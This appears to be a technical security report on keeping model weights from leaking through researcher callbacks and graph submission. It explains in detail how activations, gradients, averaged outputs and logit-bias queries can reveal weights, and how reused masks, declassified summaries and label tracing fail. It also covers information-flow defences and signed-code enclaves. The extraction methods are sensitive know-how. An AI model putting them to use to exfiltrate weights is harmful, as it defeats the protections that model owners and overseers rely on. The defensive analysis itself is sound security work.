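These checks do not transfer directly to callbacks, because they detect departures from the program that was supposed to run, and in graph submission the adversary writes that program. If a graph copies two rows of the matrix W into a callback's operand, a trusted server that reruns the graph will copy the same two rows, so the tensors will match exactly and the check will pass.

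Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects against a compromised inference system, but not against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

Rerunning graphs would still help to protect the runtime. If an attacker altered the runtime to add weights to the output of an honest graph, a clean copy would give a different result. But the check would be less sensitive than it is for text, because rounding can change almost every number in an activation. If the checker had to ignore the last bit of each 16-bit number, an attacker could hide weights in one-sixteenth of the tensor, so the check would slow the leak only 16-fold.

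To detect a leak written into the graph itself, the checker would need an independent source for what the tensor should contain. Trusted code could compute the expected contents directly from the model and the input for a standard activation, but not for a new calculation that only the researcher's graph defines.

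## Allowing only certain activations to reach the callback

A defender could send callbacks only standard activations, meaning tensors read at points in the model that the defender has listed, such as the output of layer 20. The defender can also restrict the form in which each activation is sent.

### Possible rules and their costs

The table applies five rules to a batch of 8,192 tokens, with 8,192 two-byte numbers per token.

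| Rule | Data sent | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Named points with fixed shapes | 134 MB | No readings from other points, and texts must fit a set length |
| Rounding to 4 bits per number | 34 MB | Small differences disappear |
| Mean over all tokens | 16 KB | No way to see which token caused an effect |
| Norm (length) of each token's vector | 16 KB | The vector's direction is lost |
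| Added random noise | 134 MB | More data needed for the same result |

Fixing the shape prevents a graph from encoding a message in a tensor's size. Rounding and summarizing also reduce the number of bits that cross the boundary, so they work partly as a bandwidth cap.

Summaries are enough for some common experiments. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the answer changes. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs researchers' experiments on large models, can do both steps on its own servers and return only a score. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) found this much faster than using Petals, an older system that sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing. Researchers who want to discover what an activation represents usually need the full vectors.

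### Why a named point is not enough

The name of a point in the graph specifies where a tensor is read, but not what the tensor contains. If research code can change the operations before that point, it can put weights there. In the toy example with y = xW, the defender might approve y for release. The research code can then overwrite y with two rows of W before it is read, and the tensor sent will still have the right shape and come from the approved point.

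A defender can't assume such changes are suspicious, because researchers routinely change activations to find out what they do. NNsight, the library that researchers use to write experiments for NDIF, makes this easy. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, its intervention graphs connect to the model through "getters", which carry values from the model into the researcher's operations, and "setters", which carry results back. The combined graph must not contain loops. Researchers can use all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations, compute gradients and update weights.

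NDIF returns the values that the researcher marks with `.save()`. According to NNsight's guide, it also sends back anything the code prints, so a rule that covered only saved tensors would still let data out through printed output.

The service validates the user's key, and users need permission from a model's provider to access that model. Each user works with a copy of the model's parameters, so one experiment cannot alter another's model. The table of contents of the technical documentation for NDIF's remote runs has an entry for a whitelist of Python modules. A commenter on *the thinking machines tinker api is good news for ai control* says the service checks that submitted code contains only legitimate PyTorch operations, but considers running such code a far larger attack surface than running no user code.

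These checks protect the server and its other users, but they do not separate activations from weights. NDIF has little reason to separate them because it hosts open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adapt the system to keep a proprietary model's parameters secret, but they do not test this.

The version of NNsight released in November 2026 lets users write ordinary Python that runs in step with the model and can read or edit any internal value. The argument that the permitted operations are too simple to be dangerous applies less well to this version than to the original graph design.

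### Fixing the graph before the reading

An activation's name is meaningful only if the defender controls everything that happens before the activation is read. One way to do this is to split the work between two graphs. The runtime executes the defender's model graph, which holds the weights, and stops at the approved points. The researcher's graph starts from the activations released there and never receives the weights.

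Let A be the released activations and T the tensor that eventually reaches the callback. The researcher's graph computes T from A and from data the researcher already has, so

I(W; T) ≤ I(W; A) ≤ B

where B is the size of A in bits. No calculation after the reading can add information about the weights, so the defender does not have to inspect the researcher's graph. If that graph also needed weights, the defender would have to trace how each operand depends on them.

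This arrangement rules out some useful experiments. The logit lens, for example, passes an activation from the middle of the model through its final layer to show which word the model would predict at that stage. The researcher's graph cannot do this without the final layer's weights, so the runtime would have to provide the logit lens as a built-in operation.

The defender also has to limit edits to the model's activations. If a researcher can add a vector e to the input x of a linear layer, the output changes from xW to xW + eW, and subtracting the original output gives eW. When e has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, eW is row i of W, so the researcher can recover that row without knowing x. Adding a chosen vector is a standard way to steer a model's behaviour, so a ban would also block ordinary steering experiments. A compromise would be to allow edits that copy an activation from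 another run at the same point, as in activation patching, and to limit how many vectors the researcher can supply.

Inputs need a similar limit. If the model accepts arbitrary vectors in place of text, a researcher can choose inputs that expose the first layer directly. Some methods of extracting weights change an input very slightly and measure the effect on the output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains that this is impractical when a model accepts only text, because text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. Unrestricted edits would make these methods practical again.

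### How honest activations reveal a linear layer

Even if the defender enforces all these limits, activations depend on the weights and can reveal them. Suppose a linear layer computes y = xW, where x contains d numbers. An observer collects d inputs and their outputs, and stacks them as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. Then

Y = XW

If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, X has an inverse and

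W = X⁻¹Y

The 2 × 2 case needs only two observations. Suppose the input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 2), and the input (1, 2) gives (4, 5). The inputs differ by (0, 1), so the difference between the outputs, (1, 3), is the second row of W. The input (1, 1) gives the sum of the two rows, so the first row is (3, 2) − (1, 3) = (2, −1). The observer now has the whole matrix:

```
W = | 2  -1 |
    | 1   3 |
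```

If the second input had been (2, 2), its output would have been (6, 4). This is twice the first output and would have revealed nothing new.

One batch of 8,192 tokens could be enough to recover the weights of a linear layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, if the thief knows the layer's input activations as well as its outputs. The output tensor is 134 MB, the same size as the weight matrix at the same precision. In the best case for the thief, ordinary activations therefore leak the layer as fast as a graph that copies the weights outright. Real activations tend to resemble one another, so a thief would probably need more tokens.

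Averaging slows the leak but does not stop it. The mean of the outputs equals the mean of the inputs multiplied by W, so each batch still provides one input-output pair, and 8,192 sufficiently different batches determine W.

Norms leak less information about the weights. The squared norm of xW is x(WWᵀ)xᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. For d = 8,192, WWᵀ contains about 33.6 million distinct numbers, so a thief would need at least that many norms to find it. Even then, the thief would know W only up to an unknown rotation or reflection of its outputs.

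Gradients are more dangerous than activations. The gradient of the third output number with respect to x is the third column of W, so a single gradient can reveal 8,192 weights. Carlini and colleagues cite 2019 work by Milli and colleagues that used gradients to steal a nearly exact copy of a small two-layer network. A defender should treat gradients across a single layer as weights.

### What changes in a real network

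Real networks apply a nonlinear function after many of their linear layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. From a zero, the observer learns only that the original number was not positive. To recover a column of W, the observer therefore needs d independent inputs for which that column's output is positive. If the output is positive half the time, the observer needs roughly twice as many tokens.

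Normalisation offers little protection if the observer can see the tensor before it is normalised. After root-mean-square normalisation, models usually multiply each number by a learned scale. The observer can normalise the vector too, then recover a single matrix that combines the learned scales with the next layer's W and works just as well for running the model. If the observer sees only normalised outputs, they can still recover everything about this matrix except its overall scale.

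Rounding matters most when inputs are similar. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the second input is (1, 1.01) instead of (1, 2). The exact output is (3.01, 2.03). Rounded to one decimal place, this becomes (3.0, 2.0), the same as the first output, so the observer learns almost nothing about the second row of W. With the original inputs, the same rounding changes nothing. More data also helps an observer average out rounding errors. If the model stores its weights at 4 or 8 bits, an approximate solution may be enough to identify each weight exactly.

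Hiding the inputs is more effective. If the observer sees Y but not X, then for any invertible matrix G,

Y = XW = (XG⁻¹)(GW)

so GW explains the outputs as well as W does. Hidden layers also separate the visible tensors with nonlinear steps, which rule out solving for the weights with simple algebra.

The defender could use this by releasing activations only between large blocks of the model. However, a thief who sees what enters and leaves each block could train a new network to imitate that block. Imitating many blocks separately may be easier than imitating the whole model from its answers, but it is still unknown how much data this would take for a leading model.

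### Recovering the final layer of a production model

Carlini and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that a commercial language model's outputs can reveal its weights. A language model's final layer turns a hidden vector of h numbers into one score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary, and l is much larger than h. In LLaMA 7B, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

Because all the scores come from h numbers, every list of scores lies in an h-dimensional subspace. The researchers sent a model more than h random prompts and stacked the resulting lists in a matrix. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions and measures the strength of each one. The strengths fall sharply after the first h directions, which reveals h. The same decomposition gives the final layer's weights, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

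On six open models with up to 65 billion weights, the method found h to within 1 for all except GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757. After the researchers corrected for the unknown matrix, the typical error in the weights was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities, which are closely related to scores, for only the five most likely tokens. But it also let users add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens. The researchers gave a large bias to a few tokens at a time, which brought each one into the top five and let them reconstruct the full list of scores.

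"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, with OpenAI's permission. It also reports finding the hidden dimensions of two GPT-3.5 models for $200 and $800, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimates that recovering their final layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

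The stolen layer holds a small share of the model's weights, about 2% (131 million) in LLaMA 7B. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers because of the nonlinear steps between layers. But a callback can receive much more than a customer of a commercial service can. If the defender's list includes both the final hidden vector and the scores, the unknown h × h matrix disappears, and the linear derivation gives the layer's exact effect.

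The defender has to assess the permitted readings and edits together. The five-score limit failed because users could edit the scores before the service selected the top five. Carlini and colleagues suggested allowing either biases or log-probabilities in a query, but not both, because having both made the attack ten times cheaper.

### Extracting deeper networks

Other researchers have tried to recover every layer of a network from its outputs alone. Most of this work uses small ReLU networks. Each ReLU neuron switches on or off as the input changes, and the points where it switches reveal its weights.

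*Navigating the Deep* (2025) extended such attacks to deeper networks but did not recover all the weights. The paper reports coverage of 71% to 92%, a measure that increases as an attack recovers more of the weights that affect the output. Recovering some of the missing weights would require more queries. Others are "unreachable" by the method, and extra data did not reduce their number.

Extracting the weights is harder if the attacker sees only the network's final choice, such as "cat" or "dog", without scores. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that earlier methods fail for neurons whose switching is never visible to the attacker. It proposes recovering the combined contribution of these neurons by using neurons in the next layer. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) applies a similar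 technique to individual unreachable weights.

These results are weak evidence about large language models. Carlini and colleagues list several obstacles to using earlier attacks of this type on them, including text inputs, other nonlinear functions, attention layers and size. The results also underestimate the risk from callbacks, because an attacker who can read the activations on both sides of a layer does not have to infer them from the final output.

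### Attacks on partly shielded models

Companies that install private models on customers' devices also have to expose some activations. A hardware enclave can hide the weights from the device's owner, but enclaves are generally too slow and too small to run a whole language model. Designers therefore run the large matrix multiplications on the device's GPU, whose memory the owner can read. The enclave gives the GPU a disguised copy of the weights, for example with the rows in a secret order, and keeps the information needed to undo the disguise.

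*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on a scheme of this kind called TransLinkGuard. The enclave adds a random mask m to an activation a before releasing it. If we ignore the secret ordering, the GPU then computes (a + m)W, and the enclave subtracts mW to get aW. Computing mW for every new mask would require the enclave to do the kind of large multiplication the scheme is meant to avoid. Practical designs instead store a small number K of masks with their products, and create new masks by mixing the stored ones in random proportions.

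These mixtures all lie in a K-dimensional subspace, while the activations have thousands of dimensions. An attacker who observes many masked activations can therefore identify the subspace and then recover the secret ordering and the weights. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight LLaMA-3 model in about six minutes, and showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion weights. They assumed that the enclave was perfectly secure.

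Other attacks exploit the disguised weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) uses low-rank structure to break a scheme called ArrowCloak. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes two earlier attacks that compare disguised weights with those of a similar public model. It also develops a general attack on disguises built from the same basic operations and proposes two new operations to resist it.

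These attacks do not apply directly to a callback that receives only approved activations, because it does not get a disguised copy of the weights. The failure of reused masks is still relevant to any defender who plans to add noise. If the callback's result does not return to the model, the defender's task is easier than the enclave's in one respect. The runtime never has to remove the noise, so it can generate new noise for every number with little computation.

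### Noise and differential privacy

Carlini and colleagues tested a defence against their own attack by adding random noise to the scores from GPT-2, ada and babbage. They then recomputed the final layer and measured its error. They concluded that enough noise would prevent the attack but could make the scores less useful. The experiment was preliminary and did not establish how much noise honest users could tolerate.

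The noise in their test stayed the same whenever a prompt was repeated. Otherwise, a researcher could send the same prompt n times and average the results, reducing the noise by a factor of √n. With 10,000 repetitions, it would fall to a hundredth of its original size.

Fixed noise does not prevent an observer from averaging over different prompts. Suppose the observer knows the inputs to a linear layer with d = 8,192, typical inputs have size 1 and vary independently, and typical weights have size 0.02. The outputs then have a typical size of 0.02 × √8,192, or about 1.8. If the runtime adds noise of the same size, it would spoil many individual readings, but an observer with n tokens could still estimate each weight with a typical error of about 1.8/√n. With 500 million tokens, fewer than researchers commonly use to train sparse autoencoders, the error is 0.00008, or 0.4% of a typical weight,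 so the noise would not protect the layer.

Noise does reduce how much data a malicious graph can send. If the permitted signal has average power P and the noise is Gaussian with power N, each number can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits

When the two are equal, this is half a bit, compared with 16 bits for an exact two-byte number. The runtime would have to limit the size of the numbers before adding noise, because a graph could otherwise make its signal large enough to overwhelm the noise. Even at half a bit per number, 500 million activations of 8,192 numbers could carry 256 GB, enough for a compressed copy of a 1 TB model. The total amount of data therefore still needs a limit.

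Differential privacy, the guarantee that Airavat uses, could hide a single weight well. If ε is 0.01, changing one weight alters the probability of any result by about 1% at most. But the guarantee weakens as more weights change together. Changing 1,000 weights can alter the probability by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a large model has billions of weights. A guarantee strong enough to cover all of them would require the results to be nearly the same whichever weights the model had, so a researcher could learn almost nothing about the model from them.

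## Tracing how weights flow through a graph

A defender who lets the researcher's graph use weights needs to know how each callback operand depends on them. Information-flow analysis finds this out by tracking secret data from one operation to the next, usually before the program runs. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for shared computers that held data at different levels of sensitivity, and most of the theory also applies to computation graphs.

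### Labels

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) attaches a label, called a security class, to every piece of stored data. The simplest version has two labels, public and secret, and forbids secret data from flowing into storage labeled public. When an operation combines several inputs, its result takes the least restrictive label that covers all the inputs' labels. With two labels, the result is secret if any input is secret.

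Labels can also be sets. In Denning's example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a result computed from a medical and a financial record has both labels and may flow only to places cleared for both. Denning calls this structure a lattice because any two labels have a single smallest label that covers both. A defender with several secret models could give each its own label in the same way.

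If every operation in a sequence obeys the flow rule, the whole sequence does too. This helps against composition attacks, which defeat checks that treat each operation in isolation. A slice of the weights keeps the label "secret" through every later operation, so a check at the callback can still detect that it came from the weights.

Information can flow from one variable to another without being copied. Suppose b starts at 1 and a program contains the line "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who reads b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow. To cover it, the checker adds the condition's label to everything the conditional code might change.

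*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a version of the check simple enough to include in most compilers. One intended application is Lampson's confinement problem, because the check can prove that a program's public results do not depend on its secret inputs. Denning's model leaves out covert channels such as the load on the computer.

### Noninterference

Labels are a method of analysis. The property that a defender wants to prove is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define for groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if deleting all of its commands from a session would leave the second group's view unchanged. For a graph f with a public input x and secret weights W, the equivalent condition is

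f(x, W) = f(x, W′)

for every x and every pair of weight sets W and W′ of the same shape. If the output stays the same whatever the weights are, it reveals nothing about them.

*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) also adapts noninterference to machine learning, but the secret is training data that some users are not allowed to access.

Label tracing is stricter than noninterference. The tensor W − W is all zeros for any finite weights, so it reveals nothing, but a tracer labels it secret because W is secret. Goguen and Meseguer criticised flow analysis for flagging many such cases, which cannot cause a leak but still need attention. For weights, these false alarms are a minor problem. The larger problem is that most alarms are correct, because nearly everything useful that a model computes depends on its weights.

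### Why graphs suit this analysis, and what complicates it

In an ordinary program, a checker often cannot tell which part of memory a pointer refers to, so it has to allow for every possibility. An XLA graph avoids this problem because each operation names its inputs and produces a new tensor. The set of built-in operations is also small enough for someone to write a label rule for each. Shapes are usually fixed, so the checker knows exactly which entries a fixed slice copies. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the simple control flow of these graphs makes formal proofs possible, whereas analysis of ordinary compiled programs can usually only point out potential leaks.

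Graphs can still contain branches and loops. JAX cannot trace an ordinary Python loop whose length depends on a traced value, so the programmer has to use JAX's own loop operation, which appears in the graph. If a branch depends on the weights, the analyser has to label everything computed in it as secret, including whether a callback inside it is called.

In a loop, a tensor computed in one iteration can affect the next, so the analyser repeats its analysis until no label changes. With two labels this ends quickly, because each tensor's label can change only once, from public to secret. If the weights determine when the loop stops, the number of iterations is secret too.

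Dynamic shapes can carry information in the same way. An operation that returns only the positive entries of W produces a list whose length depends on the weights. An analyser that treats all shapes as public would miss this leak.

Custom calls are the hardest to trace because the graph contains only the operator's name. The safe rule is to label every result secret if any operand is secret. An operator that keeps data between calls needs a stricter rule, since it could receive weights in one call and return them in a later call whose operands are all public.

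A defender who has the operator's code could write a more precise summary of which inputs affect which outputs. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, warn that writing such summaries by hand is tedious and can introduce errors. They instead have a language model propose a summary. A separate algorithm then works out which flows must be impossible for the summary to be correct, and tries to prove that those flows cannot occur. They developed the method for library functions in ordinary programs, so applying it to accelerator kernels would be new.

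### A worked example

The toy layer from earlier, with its output now called h, shows the uses and limits of labels. The graph also computes three tensors: s, the mean of all the numbers in h; t, the shape of h; and u, the first two rows of W.

| Tensor | Inputs to the operation | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = xW | x (public), W (secret) | (1, 3, 6), (−2, 10, 11) | Secret |
| s = mean of h | h (secret) | 4.83 | Secret |
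| t = shape of h | Shapes of x and W (public) | (2, 3) | Public |
| u = slice of W | W (secret) | (2, −1, 0), (1, 3, −2) | Secret |

All four labels are correct. Changing W can change h, s and u, but not t, which depends only on shapes that the adversary already knows.

If the defender allows only public tensors to reach the callback, the researcher receives t but no activations. If the defender also allows secret tensors, the callback can receive both h and u. Yes-or-no tracing therefore either blocks every useful activation or fails to separate activations from copied weights.

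Adding a third label, "activation", for the product of an input x and a weight matrix W would not solve this, because a researcher who can choose x freely can make xW equal W. The label would be trustworthy only if the defender also controlled x.

Recording which weights affect each number is also not enough. The first number in h depends on the four weights in the first column of W, while each number in u depends on one weight. But a list of these dependencies does not show how strongly each weight affects the result, so a long list does not prove that the weights are well mixed.

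Yes-or-no tracing has a narrower use in exempting some callbacks from data caps. A callback that loads training data, for example, may need only a step number and a position in a file. If the analyser proves that the weights affect neither these values nor whether the call is made, the defender can exempt the call from any cap. This would allow heavy data loading under an otherwise strict cap.

### Declassification

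The defender needs a declassification rule to let some secret results out. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives the example of releasing the average of a secret list of salaries, which noninterference would forbid because the average changes when a salary does. The paper sorts release policies by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A complete rule for s might cover all four.

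| Dimension | Example rule for s |
|---|---|
| What | The mean of xW for the chosen text, as a 16-bit number |
| Who | Only the defender's staff can define or change a release |
| Where | Only at a release operation that the trusted runtime inserts |
| When | Once per job, after the job ends |

A rule that covers only some of these points can fail. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop log four digits of a credit card number for each purchase, but does not specify who chooses the digits. An attacker can ask for different digits each time and collect the whole number.

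As with a named activation, a graph can overwrite h before its mean is released. If the graph fills h with copies of a single weight, releasing the mean reveals that weight.

*A Model for Delimited Information Release* calls this kind of abuse a laundering attack and proposes a condition to rule it out. The defender lists which expressions over the original secrets a program may release. The program must produce the same public output for any two secrets that give those expressions the same values.

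Suppose the first weight in the toy layer rises from 2 to 3 and the second falls from −1 to −2. The sum of the first row stays the same, and so does s. A graph that returns the real s outputs 4.83 in both cases. A graph that returns the first weight labeled as s outputs 2 and then 3, so it fails the test.

The condition protects only what the approved results leave undetermined. If the defender approves the release of h, and x has enough independent rows for h to determine W, then a program that releases W outright also passes, because no two different weight matrices give the same h. Sabelfeld and Sands make the same point about encryption, where permission to release a reversible function of a secret also permits release of the secret itself, because the definition doesn't account for how hard the function is to reverse.

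They also propose a principle called non-occlusion, under which an approved release must not hide other leaks. They judge that robust declassification satisfies this principle but delimited release does not. Robust declassification requires that an attacker who can change part of the system learn no more than one who only observes it.

This standard is hard to meet in graph submission, where the researcher writes the operations that lead to the release. The defender could meet it by computing s in the separate model graph described earlier. *Localized Delimited Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) argues that preventing laundering requires controls along several dimensions together, and it combines limits on what a program releases with limits on where the release happens.

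The release operation also needs a precise policy. Goguen and Meseguer considered it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt a "trusted process" from the security rules entirely. A release operation that may send only one 16-bit mean is much easier to verify than a general module with permission to declassify tensors.

### Counting possible outputs

Quantitative information flow measures a leak in bits, so a defender can accept small leaks and refuse large ones. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), bases the measure on the chance that an adversary guesses the whole secret in one try. If the secret is equally likely to have any of M values, this chance is 1/M at first. After the adversary sees the output of a deterministic program with N possible outputs, the average chance is N/M. The chance has grown by a factor of N, and Smith defines the leak as

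log₂ N bits

A program that reveals the last five bits of a 32-bit number has 32 possible outputs and leaks five bits. Boreale (2014), in *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs*, notes that log₂ N, where N is the number of possible outputs, is still an upper limit when the inputs are not uniformly distributed, as with real weights, or when the program uses random numbers.

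Many earlier definitions used Shannon entropy, which measures the average leak. Smith shows how this can mislead by comparing two programs, here with a 64-bit secret. The first outputs the secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The second always outputs the last nine bits. The first leaks about 8.2 bits on average and the second leaks nine, so the first appears safer. Yet it reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second leaves the adversary with a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing the secret. Counting possible outputs instead gives about 61 bits for the first and nine for the second. This matters for callbacks because a hostile graph could send harmless results most of the time and weights occasionally.

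In the example, t has only one possible value, so the count gives it zero bits. s is a 16-bit number, so it has at most 65,536 possible values and can leak at most 16 bits. If h and u each hold six 16-bit numbers, each can leak at most 96 bits. The count does not distinguish h from u either, but it gives an upper limit on the leak whichever one the graph sends.

Over n calls, s can reveal at most 16n bits, so moving 250 GB of compressed weights through it would take 125 billion calls. This limit holds even if the graph encodes other data in s.

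It also holds if the adversary chooses each call after seeing the previous results. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, by Boreale and Pampaloni, compares adaptive adversaries with those who fix all their queries in advance. Non-adaptive adversaries can achieve as much, but their sequence of queries may need to be longer, at most by a factor equal to the number of available queries. This limit offers little reassurance here, since a researcher who can write any graph has an enormous number of queries available.

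### When a tighter bound is possible

Without further analysis, log₂ N is the size of the tensor in bits, which is the general limit on each call. The theory gives a smaller limit when a graph can produce fewer results than the tensor's format allows. A yes-or-no comparison leaks at most one bit, even if the framework stores the answer as a 32-bit number, and choosing the most likely token from a vocabulary of 32,000 leaks at most 15 bits. These smaller limits are reliable only if the runtime performs the final comparison or choice itself, or verifies that the released value has one of the permitted forms.

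Results from several calls can overlap, so adding up the limits for each call can overstate the total. Smith contrasts password guessing, which tests whether a secret equals a guess, with binary search, which tests whether it is larger. Each test has two possible answers, so an analyser that examines one call at a time would give both the same score. But 1,000 equality tests can separate at most 1,001 groups of secrets, or about 10 bits, while 1,000 well-chosen comparisons can reveal 1,000 bits.

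The honest version of s has a tighter limit for a different reason. Let cᵢ be the total of column i of x and rᵢ the total of row i of W. The sum of all the numbers in h is

c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃ + c₄r₄

In the toy layer, the column totals are 1, 1, 3 and 4, and the row totals are 1, 2, 2 and 5. The sum is 29, and dividing by six gives 4.83. s depends on W only through the four row totals, however many texts the researcher tries.

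For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of 16-bit integers, each row total fits in 29 bits, so all the totals take up about 30 KB, compared with 134 MB for the matrix itself. After about 15,000 calls, the fixed 30 KB limit is lower than 16n bits. This limit applies only if trusted code computes s from public inputs in exact arithmetic. Floating-point rounding errors depend on individual weights and could reveal slightly more. If x comes from an earlier layer, s also depends on that layer's weights.

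Such algebra is feasible for a few fixed summaries of a single layer, but for an arbitrary graph, an analyser would have to count the results that billions of weights could produce through many nonlinear steps. Smith left open how static analysis, which examines a program without running it, could enforce limits based on this measure. For most research graphs, the tensor's size is likely to remain the only limit a defender can calculate reliably.

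### Existing analysers

No published analyser for JAX, StableHLO, ONNX, TensorFlow or PyTorch graphs appears to track whether secret weights reach a callback. The closest is Küchler and colleagues' Batch Isolation Checker for ONNX, a standard format for exchanging models between frameworks. Servers often process several users' requests in one batch, and a malicious graph could copy one user's data into another's answer. The checker tries to prove that each answer depends only on the request of the user who receives it.

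The checker gives each user a number and runs a version of the graph that calculates labels instead of ordinary results. Each tensor entry has its own label, so the checker can follow individual entries through a slice. The label stores only the smallest and largest numbers of the users whose data could have influenced the entry, because a full list of users would take too much memory. The entry depends on one user if the two numbers are equal, but if they differ, data from at least two users has mixed. The checker reports a possible leak when mixed data reaches an answer.

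Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, totaling about 1 TB. It proved 361 free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269. It reached neither result for the other 1,050. For the analysis to finish, a model needed a batch, fixed tensor sizes and a label rule for each of its operations.

The leaks came from one operation, which compresses numbers to eight bits using the smallest and largest values in the whole tensor, so one user's data can slightly change another's result. These dependencies were real, but Küchler and colleagues thought they might be difficult to exploit. They do not report a false alarm rate. As in the toy example, a yes-or-no label does not distinguish a faint influence from a complete copy.

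Checking each model took less than 30 minutes on a 32-core server without a GPU. The files averaged about 600 MB, so the test does not show how the method would perform on a model a thousand times larger. Automatic checking is still much more practical than reading the graph by hand, because the researchers' test attacks added only 19 operations to a model that had more than 4,000.

The checker labels weights as neutral, treating them as harmless constants. To adapt it, a defender could treat the weights as another user's data and the callback operands as answers. The checker would then prove that some operands do not depend on the weights, but it would flag h, s and u alike. No published test covers this use.

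SecretFlow, a framework for computing on private data, comes closer to the labels in the example. SecretFlow's *Privacy-Preserving Scientific Computing with NumPy in SPU* shows a compiler that takes a JAX program in XLA form and labels every tensor secret or public. In its demonstration, adding a public number to a secret array gives a secret array, while filling an array with copies of the public number gives a public one. According to SecretFlow's *SPU (Secure Processing Unit)*, the compiler uses these labels to generate efficient code for secure multi-party computation, in which several computers compute a result together without seeing one another's data. The labels do not test what the program may reveal, and the compiler does not support every XLA operation.

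*HEIR* (Ali, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiler of the same name that prepares programs to run on encrypted data. The compiler can accept models converted from PyTorch or JAX, but *updates on heir homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) explains that the user must mark by hand which inputs are secret. These secrets are inputs to the model, and the purpose is again to compute on hidden data. Both compilers are good evidence that software can attach secrecy labels to machine learning graphs, but neither decides whether a result is safe to release.

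Other tools look for malicious code. Ali and Case describe a proposal to search TensorFlow graphs for exploitable operations and inspect their settings, such as file paths and network addresses. They also describe MalHug, which traces data through suspicious code taken from model files and dataset scripts. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face. Like the runtime monitors, these methods would miss a slice of W sent to an authorised callback.

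### What the defender has to trust

A proof about a graph can be trusted only if the analyser's rules are correct. One wrong rule for a common operation could cause the analyser to label copied weights public in thousands of graphs. The defender can catch some mistakes by running a graph twice with the same inputs and random seed but different weights. If a tensor labelled public changes, the analyser is wrong. This test can miss mistakes, because a graph might reveal weights only for particular inputs.

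The analyser also examines the graph before XLA turns it into code for a chip. Küchler and colleagues assume that this translation is accurate, but cite work by Clifford and colleagues in which a compromised compiler inserted a backdoor into a harmless model. Analysing the final machine code would remove the need to trust the compiler, but that code contains memory addresses and lacks much of the structure that makes graphs easy to analyse.

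Goguen and Meseguer observed that proving a design secure is not enough unless someone also verifies that the running code matches it. For example, *(A)iSpy* (2026) demonstrates an attack inside ONNX Runtime, a program for training and running models. The malicious code is part of the runtime and adds no operations to the finished graph, so tools that inspect the graph cannot distinguish the attacked model from a clean one. The paper suggests having a trusted layer record changes to the graph and the code behind each operation, and repeat a sample of steps on independent software.

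The runtime must also execute the same graph that the analyser approved. A cryptographic fingerprint of the graph can detect later edits, but the approval must also cover the code registered for each custom call, which someone could otherwise replace after the analysis. It must cover the input dimensions too, because Küchler and colleagues' proofs hold for one set of dimensions at a time, and a malicious graph could behave differently when the batch size or text length changes.

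## Approving fixed operations and doing without callbacks

A defender can also refuse to run researchers' callbacks and custom operators. The trusted runtime then executes only operations that reviewers have examined and signed, and researchers build their experiments from those operations. This removes the callback process and every route by which data could leave it. But researchers can no longer run new code beside the model, and a graph may still leak weights by combining approved operations.

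### Signed code in weight enclaves

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has an "allow by exception" rule for weight enclaves, meaning that the enclave blocks all software except what is on an approved list. Before adding code to the list, an organisation has to test it with a state attacker in mind and sign it cryptographically. The signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the code.

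The draft requires accelerators to check signatures themselves, so the rule holds even if an attacker controls the host computer. The check covers operator binaries, the small compiled programs that perform steps such as matrix multiplication, so a researcher's unsigned kernel would not start.

According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND similarly recommends that the code in a hardware enclave holding an SL4 or SL5 model be fixed in advance, audited and signed. The audit has to confirm that the code does not leak the weights and uses them directly only where necessary. Most of the protection comes from this audit, because a signature shows only who approved the code.

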